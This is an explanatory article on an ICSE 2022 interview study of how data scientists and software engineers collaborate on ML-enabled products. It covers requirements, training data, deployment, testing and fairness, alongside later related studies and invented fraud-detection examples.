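# Kästner and colleagues' ICSE 2022 study of how data scientists and software engineers work together

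## The study and how it was done

*Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (2021) is an interview study of how data scientists and software engineers work together to build software that contains machine learning. In machine learning (ML), a computer infers a rule from examples instead of a programmer writing it. The researchers were Nadia Nahar and Christian Kästner of Carnegie Mellon University, Shurui Zhou of the University of Toronto, and Grace Lewis of the Software Engineering Institute, a research center at Carnegie Mellon funded by the US Department of Defense. They interviewed 45 practitioners in 28 organizations to find out where in a project the two professions have to work together and what goes wrong when they do.

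The team posted a preprint on arXiv in October 2021. The final paper, by Nahar, Zhou and colleagues (2022), appeared in May 2022 at the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE), a leading research conference, and won a Distinguished Paper Award. ACM SIGSOFT, a professional society for software engineering, limits its Distinguished Paper Awards to a tenth of the accepted papers at the larger conferences it sponsors. In DataTalks.Club's *SE4ML*, a podcast interview, Nahar described the study as the first work of a PhD begun in 2020.

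### Models and products

A model is the component that machine learning produces. It takes an input, such as a sound recording, and returns a prediction, such as the words spoken in it. The product, also called an "ML-enabled system", is the whole software system that a user meets, including at least one model. The chapter *From Models to Systems* in Kästner's later textbook, *Machine Learning in Production* (2025), illustrates the difference with two examples. A start-up that sells automatic transcription depends entirely on its speech-recognition model, but before it can sell anything it also needs user accounts, a way to upload audio, storage, a payment service and monitoring. A tax program is a large piece of ordinary software to which the vendor might add one small model that estimates a customer's risk of an audit.

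A better model does not always make a better product. Kästner recounts that more accurate models of travelers' preferences at the hotel site Booking.com did not reliably raise sales and sometimes lowered them. One guess from the team was that customers found it creepy when the site seemed to know too much about their plans.

Data scientists usually build the model and software engineers usually build the rest of the system, and they are trained differently. Nahar and colleagues write that data science courses teach statistics, learning algorithms and model training, typically on a fixed dataset supplied with the assignment. Students seldom deploy the model or build anything around it. Software engineering courses teach students to build and run whole systems, and to trade one quality against another with a limited budget and incomplete information. Earlier research had found that both groups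 were uncomfortable doing the other's work. Software engineers without further training tend to build models naively, while data scientists prefer modeling but often end up doing engineering.

The researchers call a team a model team or a product team, depending on whether it is mainly responsible for the model or the product. A collaboration point is a place in a project where these teams, or people with different skills inside one team, must agree on something or hand something over.

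### Why the work is hard to divide

Developers normally use interfaces to split up a program that is too big for one person. An interface describes what one part of the program offers the other parts and hides how that part works inside. In the transcription service, the payment part might offer a single operation that charges an account a given amount. Whoever maintains it can rewrite the code behind that operation without telling anyone, as long as the operation behaves as before. The computer scientist David Parnas argued for dividing programs this way in 1972. It works best when teams fix their interfaces early, around whatever they expect to stay the same, because a late change makes extra work for several teams. Organizations also tend to assign teams to components, so teams have to negotiate who does what when they agree on an interface.

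Software engineers knew long before machine learning that such plans can fail. Some projects need a lot of experimenting before anyone can say how to divide the work. Two responses to this are the "spiral" process, in which developers prototype the riskiest parts first, and agile development, which uses short rounds of work and little design up front.

Models make the problem worse. A model team has to explore before it can promise anything, and Nahar told DataTalks.Club that nobody can say in advance how long it will take to reach a given accuracy. Meanwhile, the rest of the product depends on the answer. In the transcription service, the model's accuracy affects how much human checking the user interface must allow for, and the cost of running the model constrains the price. The interface designers may in turn want a confidence score for every word, which limits the data scientists' choice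 of model. Each side therefore needs details that the other cannot yet provide. Nahar and colleagues knew of plenty of research on collaboration among software engineers and some on collaboration among data scientists, but none on the difficulties between the two groups.

### The four steps of the research

The researchers used grounded theory, a method for building an explanation from material such as interview transcripts instead of testing an existing hypothesis. They labeled passages of text with short codes ("open coding"), then worked out how the codes were related ("axial coding"), comparing new material with old and revising the codes as they went.

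The researchers began with 15 papers on software engineering for machine learning, which they picked by keyword search and from their own knowledge of the field. Most of these papers did not discuss problems in terms of collaboration, so the researchers marked any passage that might relate to it, such as a complaint about data quality between teams. They condensed the marked passages into nine areas of collaboration and wrote an interview guide based on them. The guide, which they published with the preprint, has questions about who owns the data, who cleans it, who plans the work and who decides how to test the system.

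The interviews then took 30 to 60 minutes each. All the participants worked on professional projects whose models were already in use or on their way there, which excluded pure data analysis and early prototypes. The interviews were semi-structured, meaning that the interviewer had a list of topics but could pursue whatever came up. The interviewers did steer participants toward problems with collaboration. They opened by saying that the study was about the challenges of collaboration, and their guide includes a follow-up question near the end on whether working with people of other backgrounds was a challenge in the project. A participant who named such a challenge at that point had been prompted to do so.

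After transcribing and coding the interviews, the researchers mapped the teams in each organization, showing who belonged to which team and who was responsible for the model, its automated training pipeline, its operation, the data and the product. They marked the reported problems at the matching places on each map and looked for problems that tended to occur with particular team arrangements. This let them connect complaints to ways of organizing work, but with 28 organizations, some arrangements had only a handful of cases.

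At the same time, they returned to the literature to see whether others had described the same problems or found remedies. They read more than 300 papers and coded 61 of them with the same set of codes. They decided against a systematic review, which uses fixed search terms and accounts for every result, because the relevant work is scattered across many fields and often lacks an obvious keyword. The 61 papers include the 15 that had shaped the interview guide, so some of the agreement between the interviews and the literature results from how the interviews were designed.

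Finally, the researchers sent the interviewees a summary and a full draft and asked whether the account was correct and whether they had learned anything from other companies' experience. Ten replied, all agreeing in general, and the researchers changed small details about two organizations. This check gives some protection against gross misreading, but the other 35 interviewees sent no comments, and it is hard to know whether they agreed.

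### The sample and what it can support

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Role (45 people) | ML 23, software engineering 9, management 5, operations 2, domain experts 2, other 4 |
| Experience (45 people) | five years or more 28, two to five years 9, under two years 8 |
| Type of organization (28) | mid-size technology 11, big tech 6, start-ups 5, outside IT 4, consulting 2 |
| Location (28) | North America 11, Asia 10, Europe 5, South America 1, Africa 1 |

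The products ranged from autonomous cars and fraud detection to a warning system for dengue fever. Only six of the organizations were big tech companies, a deliberate choice because the researchers reasoned that most projects new to machine learning are outside big tech and often face different problems. Nahar told DataTalks.Club that the team wanted to focus on mid-size companies because they have the most problems. The researchers found people through personal networks, ML events, LinkedIn and recommendations. They aimed for a variety of roles, companies and countries, and later recruited to fill gaps. They stopped when they judged that they had reached saturation, the point at which further interviews add little new.

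Interviews are a sensible way to find out what kinds of trouble occur and how they come about, but they can't show how common those troubles are. The number of participants who mention a problem is not a rate for the industry, or even a firm rate for the sample, since someone who never mentions a problem may still have it. The paper's introduction cites two alarming percentages, which come from the press rather than the interviews: a 2019 VentureBeat report that 87% of ML projects fail and a 2020 claim by the consultancy Gartner that 53% never get from prototype to production.

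Among the interviewees, people in ML roles outnumber software engineers by more than two to one, so more of them were in a position to complain about software engineers than about data scientists. The preprint's participant list shows only one interviewee for 14 of the 28 organizations, including four of the six big tech companies. Judging by the job titles in that list, the researchers interviewed both a software engineer and someone on the data science side at only about seven organizations. They interviewed few managers and no clients or dedicated data experts, so when a data scientist says that a client expected the impossible or that another team supplied poor data, the study usually lacks the other side's account. Developers on government projects also turned down interviews more often than others.

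The interviews also contain only what people said about their work. Nahar acknowledged this to DataTalks.Club and gave it as a reason for studying open-source products next, where researchers can examine the code and documents directly. The interviews predate much of a change that Kästner describes in *From Models to Systems*, in which some projects no longer train their own model and instead write prompts for a large general-purpose model that an outside organization trains and controls.

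### Two organizations, and where the problems gathered

The variety among the 28 organizations was itself a finding. Organization 3, a consulting firm, was building a health product for a government client around a model that identifies pathogens. A single team of eight did all the work, building the model first and then the product around it. Its members had roughly equal negotiating power, meaning the ability to get others to meet their requests, but the only data scientist still felt somewhat isolated. The team got its data from public sources, kept a fairly formal distance from the client and received feedback only when something went wrong.

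In organization 7, the product team and the model team worked for different companies. The small product team was developing a quality-control system for its own production process and had outsourced the model to a firm where four data scientists worked on it, two of them with some background in software engineering. The product team set the requirements and supplied confidential training data. The model team delivered a working service that took inputs from the product and returned predictions. The teams had a distant relationship, and the product team clearly had more power. Both interviewees from this organization were data science researchers, so nobody on the product team gave its view.

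Nahar and colleagues found no overall pattern that would sort organizations like these into types, but they did find patterns at individual collaboration points. Most problems arose at three of these points. In requirements and planning, people must decide what the product should do, what that requires of the model and how long the work will take. For training data, the model team has to get enough data of good enough quality, usually from someone else who collects or owns it. Integration means making the model work as part of the product, which includes testing the two together and monitoring them in use. Dealings with lawyers and operations staff came up far less often. Many interviewees also brought up unstable ML libraries, but the researchers set the topic aside because developers have largely the same problem with any software library.

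Four themes run across these collaboration points: communication, documentation, engineering, and process. People of different backgrounds misunderstand one another, and the researchers recommend teaching each side, as well as managers and customers, something about the other's work. Teams seldom document what they expect of one another, least of all for data and models. The researchers also argue that organizations underestimate the engineering work needed to turn a model into a product that others can operate and maintain. Finally, the exploratory work of modeling does not fit the usual processes for planning software. The researchers had no ready-made process that covers both, and they called for research on one.

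## Agreeing on requirements and training data

In an ideal top-down project, the product team would agree with the client on what the product must do, then work out the requirements for each part, including the model, before anyone started building. Nahar and colleagues found that few if any of the 28 organizations worked this way. Thirteen built a model first and a product around it later. Another thirteen added a model to a product that was already planned or in use. The other two developed the model and the product in parallel.

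### Model first or product first

Starting with the model shows whether the data can support a useful prediction before anyone pays for the rest of the product, and Nahar and colleagues think this order is often advisable for that reason. But data scientists who gather requirements on their own tend to ask only about the model. The consulting firm that built the pathogen product worked this way, and one of its engineers said that customers were fairly happy with the results but disliked how the system looked and worked. Where a separate product team existed, it usually joined late, had little negotiating power, and had to build around whatever the model could do.

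Starting with the product gives the model a clear purpose, but the product team may make promises or choose the data without asking a data scientist. At organization 7, which had outsourced its model, a data scientist said of the product team's choice of data, "I had no say on that." A data scientist at a big tech company recalled a project manager who wanted to claim that the system had "no false positives", meaning it would never raise a false alarm. The study classes that company as model-first, so starting with the model doesn't prevent unrealistic promises either.

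The two organizations that developed the model and the rest of the product in parallel reported fewer problems. A participant at one said data scientists joined the negotiations over product requirements and could reject unrealistic ones early. But both organizations were start-ups, and people in a small company may talk more regardless of the order in which they work.

### Why model requirements arrive vague

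Many model teams received little more than some data and a request to predict something accurately. On a crop-analysis project, the model team could not decide which data to include because it did not know which situations the model was meant to cover.

The product team often has little idea what a model can do, and the model team does not understand the product well enough to fill in missing requirements. Clients also refine what they want after seeing a model's output. As a result, data scientists often have to learn how the whole product works, and some talk to the client directly instead of going through the product team.

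In *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down*, Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues (2026) followed this process through 15 months of a project to build a model that sorts citizens' proposals by theme on Brazil's national participation platform. They reconstructed 95 requirements and criteria for judging the system from project records. The team had written down only 38 of them as requirements or criteria, and none of the 17 criteria for whether the project was worthwhile. A political scientist on the project expected "a high hit rate" but admitted that nobody had defined one. Some expectations came up only when people saw concrete results. The first author was on the team, which gave the researchers unusual access but meant he was analyzing decisions he had taken part in.

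When model requirements were specific, they nearly always concerned accuracy, privacy or security. Data owners and the law usually impose privacy and security rules, so a model team hears about them early. Often nobody sets requirements for speed or memory use until the product runs into trouble. Some participants said that neglecting response time or scalability had caused problems at integration. Fairness requirements were almost absent.

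Nahar and colleagues write that product-first organizations often set limits on speed, memory and explainability, but their evidence for this is thin. Only three participants reported a speed requirement, and just one of them worked at a product-first organization. In the Brazilian project, the developers ran their model on graphics processors in a lab and then found that the production servers had none. Nobody had stated at the start that the model had to run on ordinary processors.

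### An invented example

Suppose a payment company wants a model that detects fraud. Of 10,000 payments, 100 are fraudulent. One model catches 90 of the fraudulent payments and wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 legitimate ones. A second model flags nothing.

| | Fraud model | Flags nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 90 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Honest payments wrongly flagged | 99 of 9,900 | 0 of 9,900 |
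| Correct decisions | 9,891 | 9,900 |
| Accuracy | 98.91% | 99% |

The useless model has the higher accuracy, because honest payments outnumber frauds by 99 to 1 and accuracy counts every payment equally. It has no false positives, so it would satisfy the project manager too.

A fraud model typically gives each payment a score, and the product flags payments that score above a chosen cutoff. A higher cutoff means fewer false alarms but more missed frauds. The right balance depends on how the product handles flagged payments. Reviewing 99 false alarms may be a tolerable amount of work for an employee, but if the product blocks cards automatically, those false alarms will anger 99 customers. The product team knows how flagged payments will be handled, and the model team knows what balance it can achieve, so they have to set the requirement together.

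A usable version, again with invented figures, might look like this:

- On last month's payments from every country where the company operates, the model catches at least 85% of frauds.
- It flags no more than 200 payments in every 10,000, which is as many as the review staff can check.
- It responds within 300 milliseconds, because the customer is waiting.
- An employee reviews every flagged payment before the company blocks a card.
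- Both teams review these figures every month.

The fraud model catches 90% of frauds and flags 189 payments, so it meets the first two conditions. The model that flags nothing fails the first. Outsiders can also judge counts like these more easily than a technical score. An engineer on the Brazilian project told Ferreira and colleagues that stakeholders could not tell what a result meant from "the F1", a single number that combines missed cases and false alarms.

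### Choosing what to predict

In the fraud example, what the model should predict is clear, but many goals are less definite. A hospital may want to find the patients with the greatest "healthcare need", but no database records that directly. A data scientist has to choose a recorded quantity to stand in for it, such as the cost of a patient's care. This quantity, which the model learns to predict, is called the target variable.

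Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, asked 15 data scientists in education and healthcare how they choose a target for a model to predict. In interviews in late 2023, the participants described past projects and then worked through a hypothetical one. They started with the data they had, tried a target, looked at the results and revised the target. They seldom defined a concept first and then collected data to measure it. "Bricolage" is the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's word for making do with the materials at hand.

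The participants weighed whether the target captured the concept, how well a model could predict it, how simple it was to explain and maintain, what it would cost, and whether it would work at other sites. They were often stricter about predictive performance than about how well the target matched the concept. One used a fixed cutoff of 0.7 for prediction, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, but none had a similar cutoff for the match with the concept. This is probably because one number can summarize predictive performance, whereas judging the match takes several kinds of evidence.

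The researchers identified five ways of arriving at a target:

- Borrowing one from an earlier project. A participant building an essay grader took over the standard performance measure from the literature, and the resulting model almost never gave the top score.
- Combining several measures. One participant estimated students' "work ethic" from the gap between their grades and what their test scores predicted.
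- Swapping one target for another. A participant predicting complications of diabetes found heart disease hard to predict and switched to kidney function.
- Using a cheap substitute and checking it against a better measure. One participant estimated reading ability from pupils' behavior in an early online lesson, then compared the estimates with the few test scores available.
- Refining the definition. A participant and a veterinarian went through 20 to 30 rounds before they had a usable definition of an animal disease.

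In the diabetes case, a client who makes a vague request for a model of "health complications" could receive a model of kidney function, chosen because the available data predicted it better. The participant accepted this because the project was only meant to demonstrate a method, and would have been more careful in a clinic. The study covers only two fields and only the data scientists' side, but it suggests that a product team should help choose what the model predicts, since that choice can change what the product does.

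### Why nobody can say how long it will take

Nineteen participants in the study by Nahar and colleagues said that uncertainty about the model made effort hard to estimate. After a failed experiment, the team may have to get new data or choose a different target. Several participants said that managers who knew little about machine learning made estimating harder. Some teams that ran out of time released a model they considered poor, and others postponed or canceled the release.

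*Agile Management for Machine Learning* (Romao, Villamizar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 27 papers on managing machine learning projects and found that effort estimation was the main difficulty reported. Agile teams often work in "sprints", short periods of fixed length that should each end with something finished. Preparing data and training a model often take longer than one sprint, and each step depends on the one before.

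### Who supplies the training data

Interviewees reported more friction over training data than over anything else. In almost every project, data scientists were unhappy with the amount or quality of data they received. Collecting and preparing data also took about 34% of practitioners' effort across seven project phases in the survey *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (2024), compared with 16% for creating the model.

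Problems depend largely on who supplies or owns the data and whether the model team can make demands of them. Three organizations each appear in two rows of this table.

| Source of data | Organizations | Who has negotiating power | Common problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product team | 7 | Product team | Too little data, poor quality, no updates |
| Public sources | 5 | Model team has almost none | Errors, sparse documentation, doubtful relevance |
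| Hired collector or labeler | 6 | Model team | Unclear instructions, unstated assumptions |
| Other teams in-house | 13 | Team that owns the data | Slow or refused access, unannounced changes |

A data scientist working on prices for online shops received a spreadsheet with only 50 rows to build a model from. The same person wanted to spend a week or two with someone who understood the data, because without constant contact a team misreads something and then builds on the mistake. Model teams often have to go through the product team to question whoever collected the data, and when the data is public, there may be nobody to ask.

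Even in-house data can be hard to get, because the team that owns it has its own priorities. A data scientist forecasting warehouse needs could not get help from the company's data team because the project's effect on profits was hard to measure. At a big tech company, a participant working on scam detection described shared tables with 4,000 or even 10,000 features, the columns a model can use as inputs. Other teams "just dump features there", the participant said, and nobody could keep track of them all. Access can be even slower in government. *From Pre-labeling to Production* (Ferreira and Rocha, 2025) studied the same Brazilian platform, where one interviewee said that requests for data or tools usually took two to three months and that first getting into the database had taken six to eight months.

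Model teams that hired their own data collectors or labelers were noticeably more satisfied, since they could say what they wanted, but they still had to say it clearly. A product manager in the autonomous-car industry gave several labeling companies the same specification, and the companies disagreed widely about the labels where it was not clear enough. Data collectors on the crop project often did not understand what the model team needed, partly because they did not always get an explanation of the whole project.

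### Skew and drift

A model can do well in development and badly in the product because the data differ between the two, a problem engineers call training-serving skew. To continue the invented example, suppose the product team supplies 100 frauds and only 100 honest payments. The model catches 90 frauds and wrongly flags one honest payment, so 90 of its 91 alarms, or 99%, are correct. In real use, with 9,900 honest payments for every 100 frauds, the same model raises 189 alarms, of which only 90, or 48%, are correct.

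Eight participants in the study reported skew between the training data and the data the product handled in use. Nahar and colleagues trace it to poor training data combined with a lack of information about production data, which left model teams unable to compare the two. Good test results can hide the problem. Guerdan and colleagues interviewed a data scientist whose model accurately predicted the results of celiac disease tests, but doctors had ordered those tests only for patients who already looked ill, and the clinic wanted to use the model on everyone. The team could not solve this problem and dropped the project.

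Drift happens when the data or the world changes after training, for example when fraudsters find new methods. The model then needs newer examples, but product teams often treat providing data as a one-time task. "Data has to be provided constantly," one participant said. The Brazilian platform gained 8,647 proposals between March and October 2025, but Ferreira and Rocha found that the team's dataset had not changed since April.

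When a model receives data continuously, another team may rename a column or start recording amounts in cents instead of dollars, and the model will keep making predictions from inputs whose meaning has changed. Most organizations in the study had no monitoring that would catch this.

### Recommended remedies

Nahar and colleagues collected advice from their participants and the literature and added their own. They did not test whether any of it works. Roughly in the order a project would need them, the main steps are these:

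1. Include data scientists when setting product requirements. They can reject an impossible promise before a client relies on it, and they learn what the product is for. This is the researchers' own conclusion, and a 2019 interview study by Vogelsang and Borg had already recommended it.

2. Teach clients and managers what machine learning can do. Two participants suggested training sessions for clients, and several papers recommend training for non-technical users. The researchers would extend it to product teams, and they also saw benefits where managers understood both fields.

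3. Set aside a fixed period for exploration at the start, with spare time in the schedule. This came from participants. It limits the cost of finding out that an idea will not work. The limit should not be too rigid, because some papers reviewed by Romao and colleagues found that strict time limits on data preparation disrupted the work.

4. Put expectations about data in writing. The researchers recommend this especially where teams are distant from each other, drawing on database research. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) gives a fuller list of what to specify, including sources, access rights, volume, format, freshness and minimum quality, each in a form that a team can test. Eight participants said that written requirements helped people understand each other.

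5. Budget for access to domain experts, the people who know what the data means. A participant at a big tech company advised planning for this early, and the researchers agree.

6. Measure how often labelers agree. One participant suggested having several people label the same items, since disagreement can reveal unclear instructions before the model learns from them. Ferreira and Rocha had three experts label 200 proposals, and for 41 of them no two experts settled on the same label. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, two of the experts scored 0.81 with each other, while the third scored only 0.34 and 0.32 with them. The third expert had probably understood the categories differently.

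7. Check incoming data automatically. Both participants and the literature recommend this. A program can reject a file with a missing column, or warn the team when the typical payment suddenly becomes a hundred times larger.

A more recent project tried several of these steps together. Romao, Araújo and colleagues (2026), in *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, describe six months of work on scam detection for a Brazilian security company. Over two weeks, data scientists, developers and the client's representatives wrote the first specification together, and the team checked whether the data and candidate models were good enough to continue. One data scientist said the checks "saved the project" by showing early that the team needed more data and labels. Another said the joint specification had revealed that response time mattered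 as much as accuracy.

The praise from the 12 people who gave feedback is weak evidence that the steps caused the success, because the researchers were evaluating their own method, the first author helped the team use it, and there was no comparison project. The method also did not make the work easier to estimate. The client's business owner called unpredictability "the only pain" that no approach they knew of had solved.

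## Model handoff, testing and responsibility for fairness

After a team trains a model, someone has to deploy it, or turn it into software that runs reliably inside the product. Most product teams in the study accessed the model through a programming interface (API), which takes an input from the product and returns a prediction. The 28 organizations divided deployment work in four ways.

| Arrangement | Organizations | Who needs engineering skills | Reported trouble |
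|---|---|---|---|
| Model team hands over code or model files | 4 | Product team | Engineers rewrite code and know too little about the model |
| Model team deploys the model itself | 18 | Model team | Data scientists struggle with infrastructure, or engineers build models they do not understand |
| One team does everything | 5 | The whole team | Both of the above, with no other team to help |
| Separate deployment team | 1 | Deployment team | None described |

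### Who deploys the model

Handing over code requires the least work from data scientists. The product team then has to turn a set of experiments into a program that runs unattended. At two of the four organizations, participants had to rewrite the data scientists' code. Nahar and colleagues also report that engineers struggled to integrate models whose context they did not know. However, the three people they cite for this are an ML engineer and two data scientists.

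When the model team deploys the model itself, the product team gets something that already works, but the model team needs both data science and software engineering skills. Of the 18 teams that did this, five consisted mostly of data scientists with little engineering ability. Both data scientists interviewed about organization 7's outsourced model said they would have preferred to have engineering support. Another seven teams consisted mostly of software engineers who had picked up some data science. At four of those seven, participants described engineers doing ML work they didn't understand well enough.

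Putting everyone in one team removes the handoff, but the team can still lack skills. Three of the five all-in-one teams had only data scientists. A data scientist on one of these teams, who was forecasting warehouse needs, tried to persuade the team lead to hire an engineer: "I just didn't want this to be my main responsibility." At a big tech company with a mixed team, a researcher said some of the company's ML engineers "just copy-paste code" and did not understand basic problems such as overfitting, where a model memorizes its training examples instead of learning a general pattern.

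The start-up with a separate deployment team let its data scientists concentrate on modeling. The researchers spoke only to its chief executive, so it is hard to know how well this worked for either team.

### Silos, jargon and code

Data scientists often worked alone until integrating the model, a pattern known as siloing. It occurred under every arrangement, even inside small teams. On a food recommendation project, the product and model teams had made different assumptions about the model's inputs and discovered this late, after a lot of back and forth.

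Seventeen participants described misunderstandings over terminology. Data scientists usually use "performance" to mean how accurate a model's predictions are, while many software engineers use it to mean how fast the software responds. If a product manager at the invented payment company asks for better performance, the data scientists might deliver a more accurate model that takes one second to respond, when the customer can wait only 300 milliseconds.

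Seventeen participants also reported poor code quality, and software engineers were especially frustrated that data scientists did not follow their standards. Seven complained about missing documentation. One start-up lost knowledge, and even the model, when people left. Five said that teams did not version their data and models as they would code. Without those records, a team may not be able to tell which model made a disputed prediction or what data it was trained on.

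### Engineers or specialists

Participants disagreed about whether data scientists should be able to do all this engineering themselves. Nahar and colleagues report that big tech interviewees in particular expected engineering skills from every data science hire. A data scientist who can deploy a model does not have to explain it to someone else first, and is more likely to notice early if it will be too slow. Other participants wanted engineers to support data scientists, who could then focus on what they do best. They suggested hiring software engineers and operations staff with basic data science knowledge to convert experimental code, monitor models and help the two groups communicate.

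The evidence doesn't settle this. The only person the paper cites for the big tech view worked at a company that also had a separate research team with fewer engineering duties, so even that company had not made everyone a generalist. Nahar and colleagues favor "T-shaped" professionals, who know one field deeply and enough about the others to work with specialists in them. That seems sensible, but someone still has to be assigned to deploy the model and given time to do it.

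### From notebook to product

Many of the disputes over code start with the computational notebook, a document in which data scientists run code a few lines at a time and see each result, such as a table or chart, directly below. For *It Comes in Notebooks*, Shome, Cruz and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners in Europe about how they turn notebook code into production software, and identified 23 kinds of change.

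Some of these changes tidy the code, for example by deleting abandoned experiments or splitting a long script into reusable parts. Others replace the judgment of the person running the notebook, who looks at each result and decides whether to go on. Once the code runs automatically, the team has to add checks that stop the program when too much data is missing, save copies of intermediate results, and set up alerts about unusual predictions. Shome and colleagues call this postponed work "oversight debt". They argue that even clean notebook code has it, so a company that budgets only for tidying won't set aside enough money.

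Some of the software engineers' complaints look a little unfair, since better habits would not have removed all the extra work. Better habits do help, and one participant who wrote well-organized notebook code from the start found the move easier. But that effort is wasted if the team drops the prototype, as often happens. The researchers recruited participants through their own networks and social media, and nearly a third came from academia, so the list of changes is more useful than any estimate of how common they are. The researchers do not settle whether AI coding agents will take over this work or leave developers understanding less of their own programs.

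### Who checks the result

Model teams almost always test accuracy offline, meaning on stored data before release. Eight participants said it was hard to decide when a model was good enough, and nine said they had no systematic way to evaluate it. The lack of systematic evaluation made other teams reluctant to adopt the model, because they could not see how anyone had tested it.

A model can pass its offline test and still fail in the product, for example because employees get so many alerts that they start approving everything. Finding such a problem requires testing the whole system. Five participants said the model team took no responsibility for the product's quality, and five reported that the product team tested the whole system only informally or had no plan to test it. Some established software companies left this testing to an existing testing department that had never tested a product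 with ML.

Problems such as drift appear only after release, but only 11 of the 28 organizations collected any telemetry, which is data on how a running product and its model behave. Where telemetry existed, it belonged to the product or operations team, and the model team could not always see it. Four participants relied on the product team to tell them when something was wrong, while others said those teams did not know enough data science to give useful feedback. All four participants cited as strongly recommending monitoring worked in big tech, where the infrastructure was most established, whereas a small company would have to pay to build more of it.

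One person interviewed by Shome and colleagues recalled that developers deliberately didn't tell the operations team about their decisions, to save time on coordination. A change to a database query then introduced errors without stopping the program. The participant said it could have caused damage "close to millions of euros", and the company added automatic alerts afterward.

### What happened to fairness

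The interview guide included questions about whether teams considered fairness, explainability and privacy, and who was responsible for them. Only two participants, both from model teams, had received a fairness requirement. Nine said fairness was not a concern for them yet. That may have been reasonable for the one analyzing operating-system crash reports, but it is less reassuring from someone working on scam detection or on software that reads prescriptions.

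Nine participants also indicated that model teams did not feel responsible for testing speed, memory use or fairness. One of the nine had received a fairness requirement, but Nahar and colleagues don't specify which of the three qualities that person was referring to when describing the model team's attitude. They are inconsistent about explainability, the ability to give people understandable reasons for a prediction. In one passage they list it among the requirements that product-first organizations often set, but in another they write that nobody required it.

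Fifteen participants reported privacy and data security requirements, which data owners and the law usually impose. But four of the fifteen said that fairness was not yet a concern.

Fairness is also harder to specify. Suppose the payment company compares its fraud model's results for immigrants with those for other customers. The figures are invented and add up to the totals in the earlier example.

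| | Immigrants | Other customers |
|---|---|---|
| Honest payments | 1,100 | 8,800 |
| Honest payments wrongly flagged | 44 (4%) | 55 (0.6%) |
| Frauds on their cards | 45 | 55 |
| Frauds caught | 40 (89%) | 50 (91%) |
| Flagged payments that are frauds | 40 of 84 (48%) | 50 of 105 (48%) |

The model still meets the company's requirements for catching fraud and limiting alerts, but an honest payment by an immigrant is more than six times as likely to be flagged as one by another customer. The company could correctly reply that its alerts are equally reliable for both groups, since 48% are correct in each case. Fraud makes up about 4% of payments on immigrants' cards and 0.6% on other customers' cards. When fraud rates differ between groups, an imperfect model whose alerts are equally reliable for both cannot also have equal rates of false alarms and missed frauds.

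A similar dispute arose over COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Kästner recounts in *Fairness*, a chapter of his textbook, that the news organization ProPublica objected that the program's error rates differed between Black and white defendants. The manufacturer replied that the program's high-risk labels were equally reliable for both groups. Choosing between such measures means deciding whose interests matter more, and a data scientist working alone has no authority to make that choice for the company.

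Nahar and colleagues report missing requirements, tests and monitoring. They do not report that any of these products was unfair, and it is an inference that nobody was responsible for fairness. The inference is strong, because if nobody specifies a quality, tests it or monitors it in use, nobody is likely to notice when it fails or to be responsible for fixing it. However, Kästner writes that volunteers do much of the fairness work in companies outside their official duties. A company can't count on that work continuing when a volunteer gets busy or leaves.

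The contrast with privacy suggests that someone takes responsibility for a quality when people outside the team can demand it. But privacy rules may also just be easier to write down, since "do not copy this data to the cloud" is clearer than "be fair".

### Remedies, and the trouble with model cards

Nahar and colleagues recommend that teams assign responsibilities explicitly, document the interfaces between them and plan monitoring from the start, with money and engineers set aside for it. They suggest checklists so that nobody forgets qualities such as fairness and explainability. They also recommend that the teams write a plan together for testing both the model and the product. For the payment company, that might mean:

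- The product team, with legal advice, decides which groups to compare and how large a difference is acceptable.
- The model team reports false alarms for each group whenever it changes the model.
- The operations team records which flagged payments turn out to be honest and shares the figures.
- A named manager decides what to do when the difference gets too large.

The company's privacy rules may prevent it from recording who is an immigrant, which Kästner lists as a common obstacle to diagnosing unfairness. Privacy rules also affect monitoring in general. One participant in the notebook study could not store any sensitive client data, so the team depended on users' complaints.

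Another suggestion was the model card, a short standard document that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. It describes what a model is for, when not to use it, what data it learned from, how well it works for different groups and what ethical issues the developers considered. It could give a product team much of the information it needs at handoff. In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (2022), Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, including Nahar, Zhou and Kästner, examined how well model cards had worked.

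They checked 132 published model documents against 22 yes-or-no questions based on the proposal. The sample included 102 documents presented as model cards and 30 ordinary descriptions for comparison. Only 35% of the documents discussed ethics or bias, and fewer than 10% explained how the developers had dealt with an ethical problem or gave measurements. One company wrote only that it had tried to avoid bias by leaving out demographic data. Leaving out this data doesn't rule out bias, since a model can often infer it from an address or other details.

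Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, showed each model's description under the label "Model Card" but did not check its contents. On average, these cards contained about as much of the recommended information as ordinary descriptions on the code-sharing site GitHub. Bhat and colleagues concluded that encouragement from above was not enough. They looked only at public documents, so a company may have had better records internally. They also checked only whether information was present, so a complete card could still have been wrong.

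They also built DocML, a tool that displays the sections of a model card beside a data scientist's notebook, and tested it on 16 people. Three of the eight who used it added something about ethics, compared with none of the eight who did not. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because even if the tool had no effect, there was a one in ten chance that all three would be in the DocML group. The tool did not help people correct the card. Of the 24 planted inconsistencies between card and notebook that each group could have fixed, the DocML group fixed nine and the other group fixed ten.

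Almost all popular models now have model cards, but the cards are not reliably informative. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found cards for 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, but their quality and structure varied widely. In a sample of 100 cards, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that over 90% covered technical matters such as how the developers had evaluated the model. Many mentioned bias and fairness, but few discussed them in any depth.

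### Fairness and safety beyond the model

In his later teaching, Kästner treats fairness as a property of the whole product. His *Fairness* chapter gives examples of problems that developers reduced without fixing the model. A photo-captioning program tended to label men as doctors and women as nurses, so its developers switched to "healthcare worker". When an online tutoring system flagged a student for possible cheating, it offered another exercise instead of making an accusation, which did less harm when the flag was wrong. A data scientist who sees only the model and its accuracy score could not have made either change alone.

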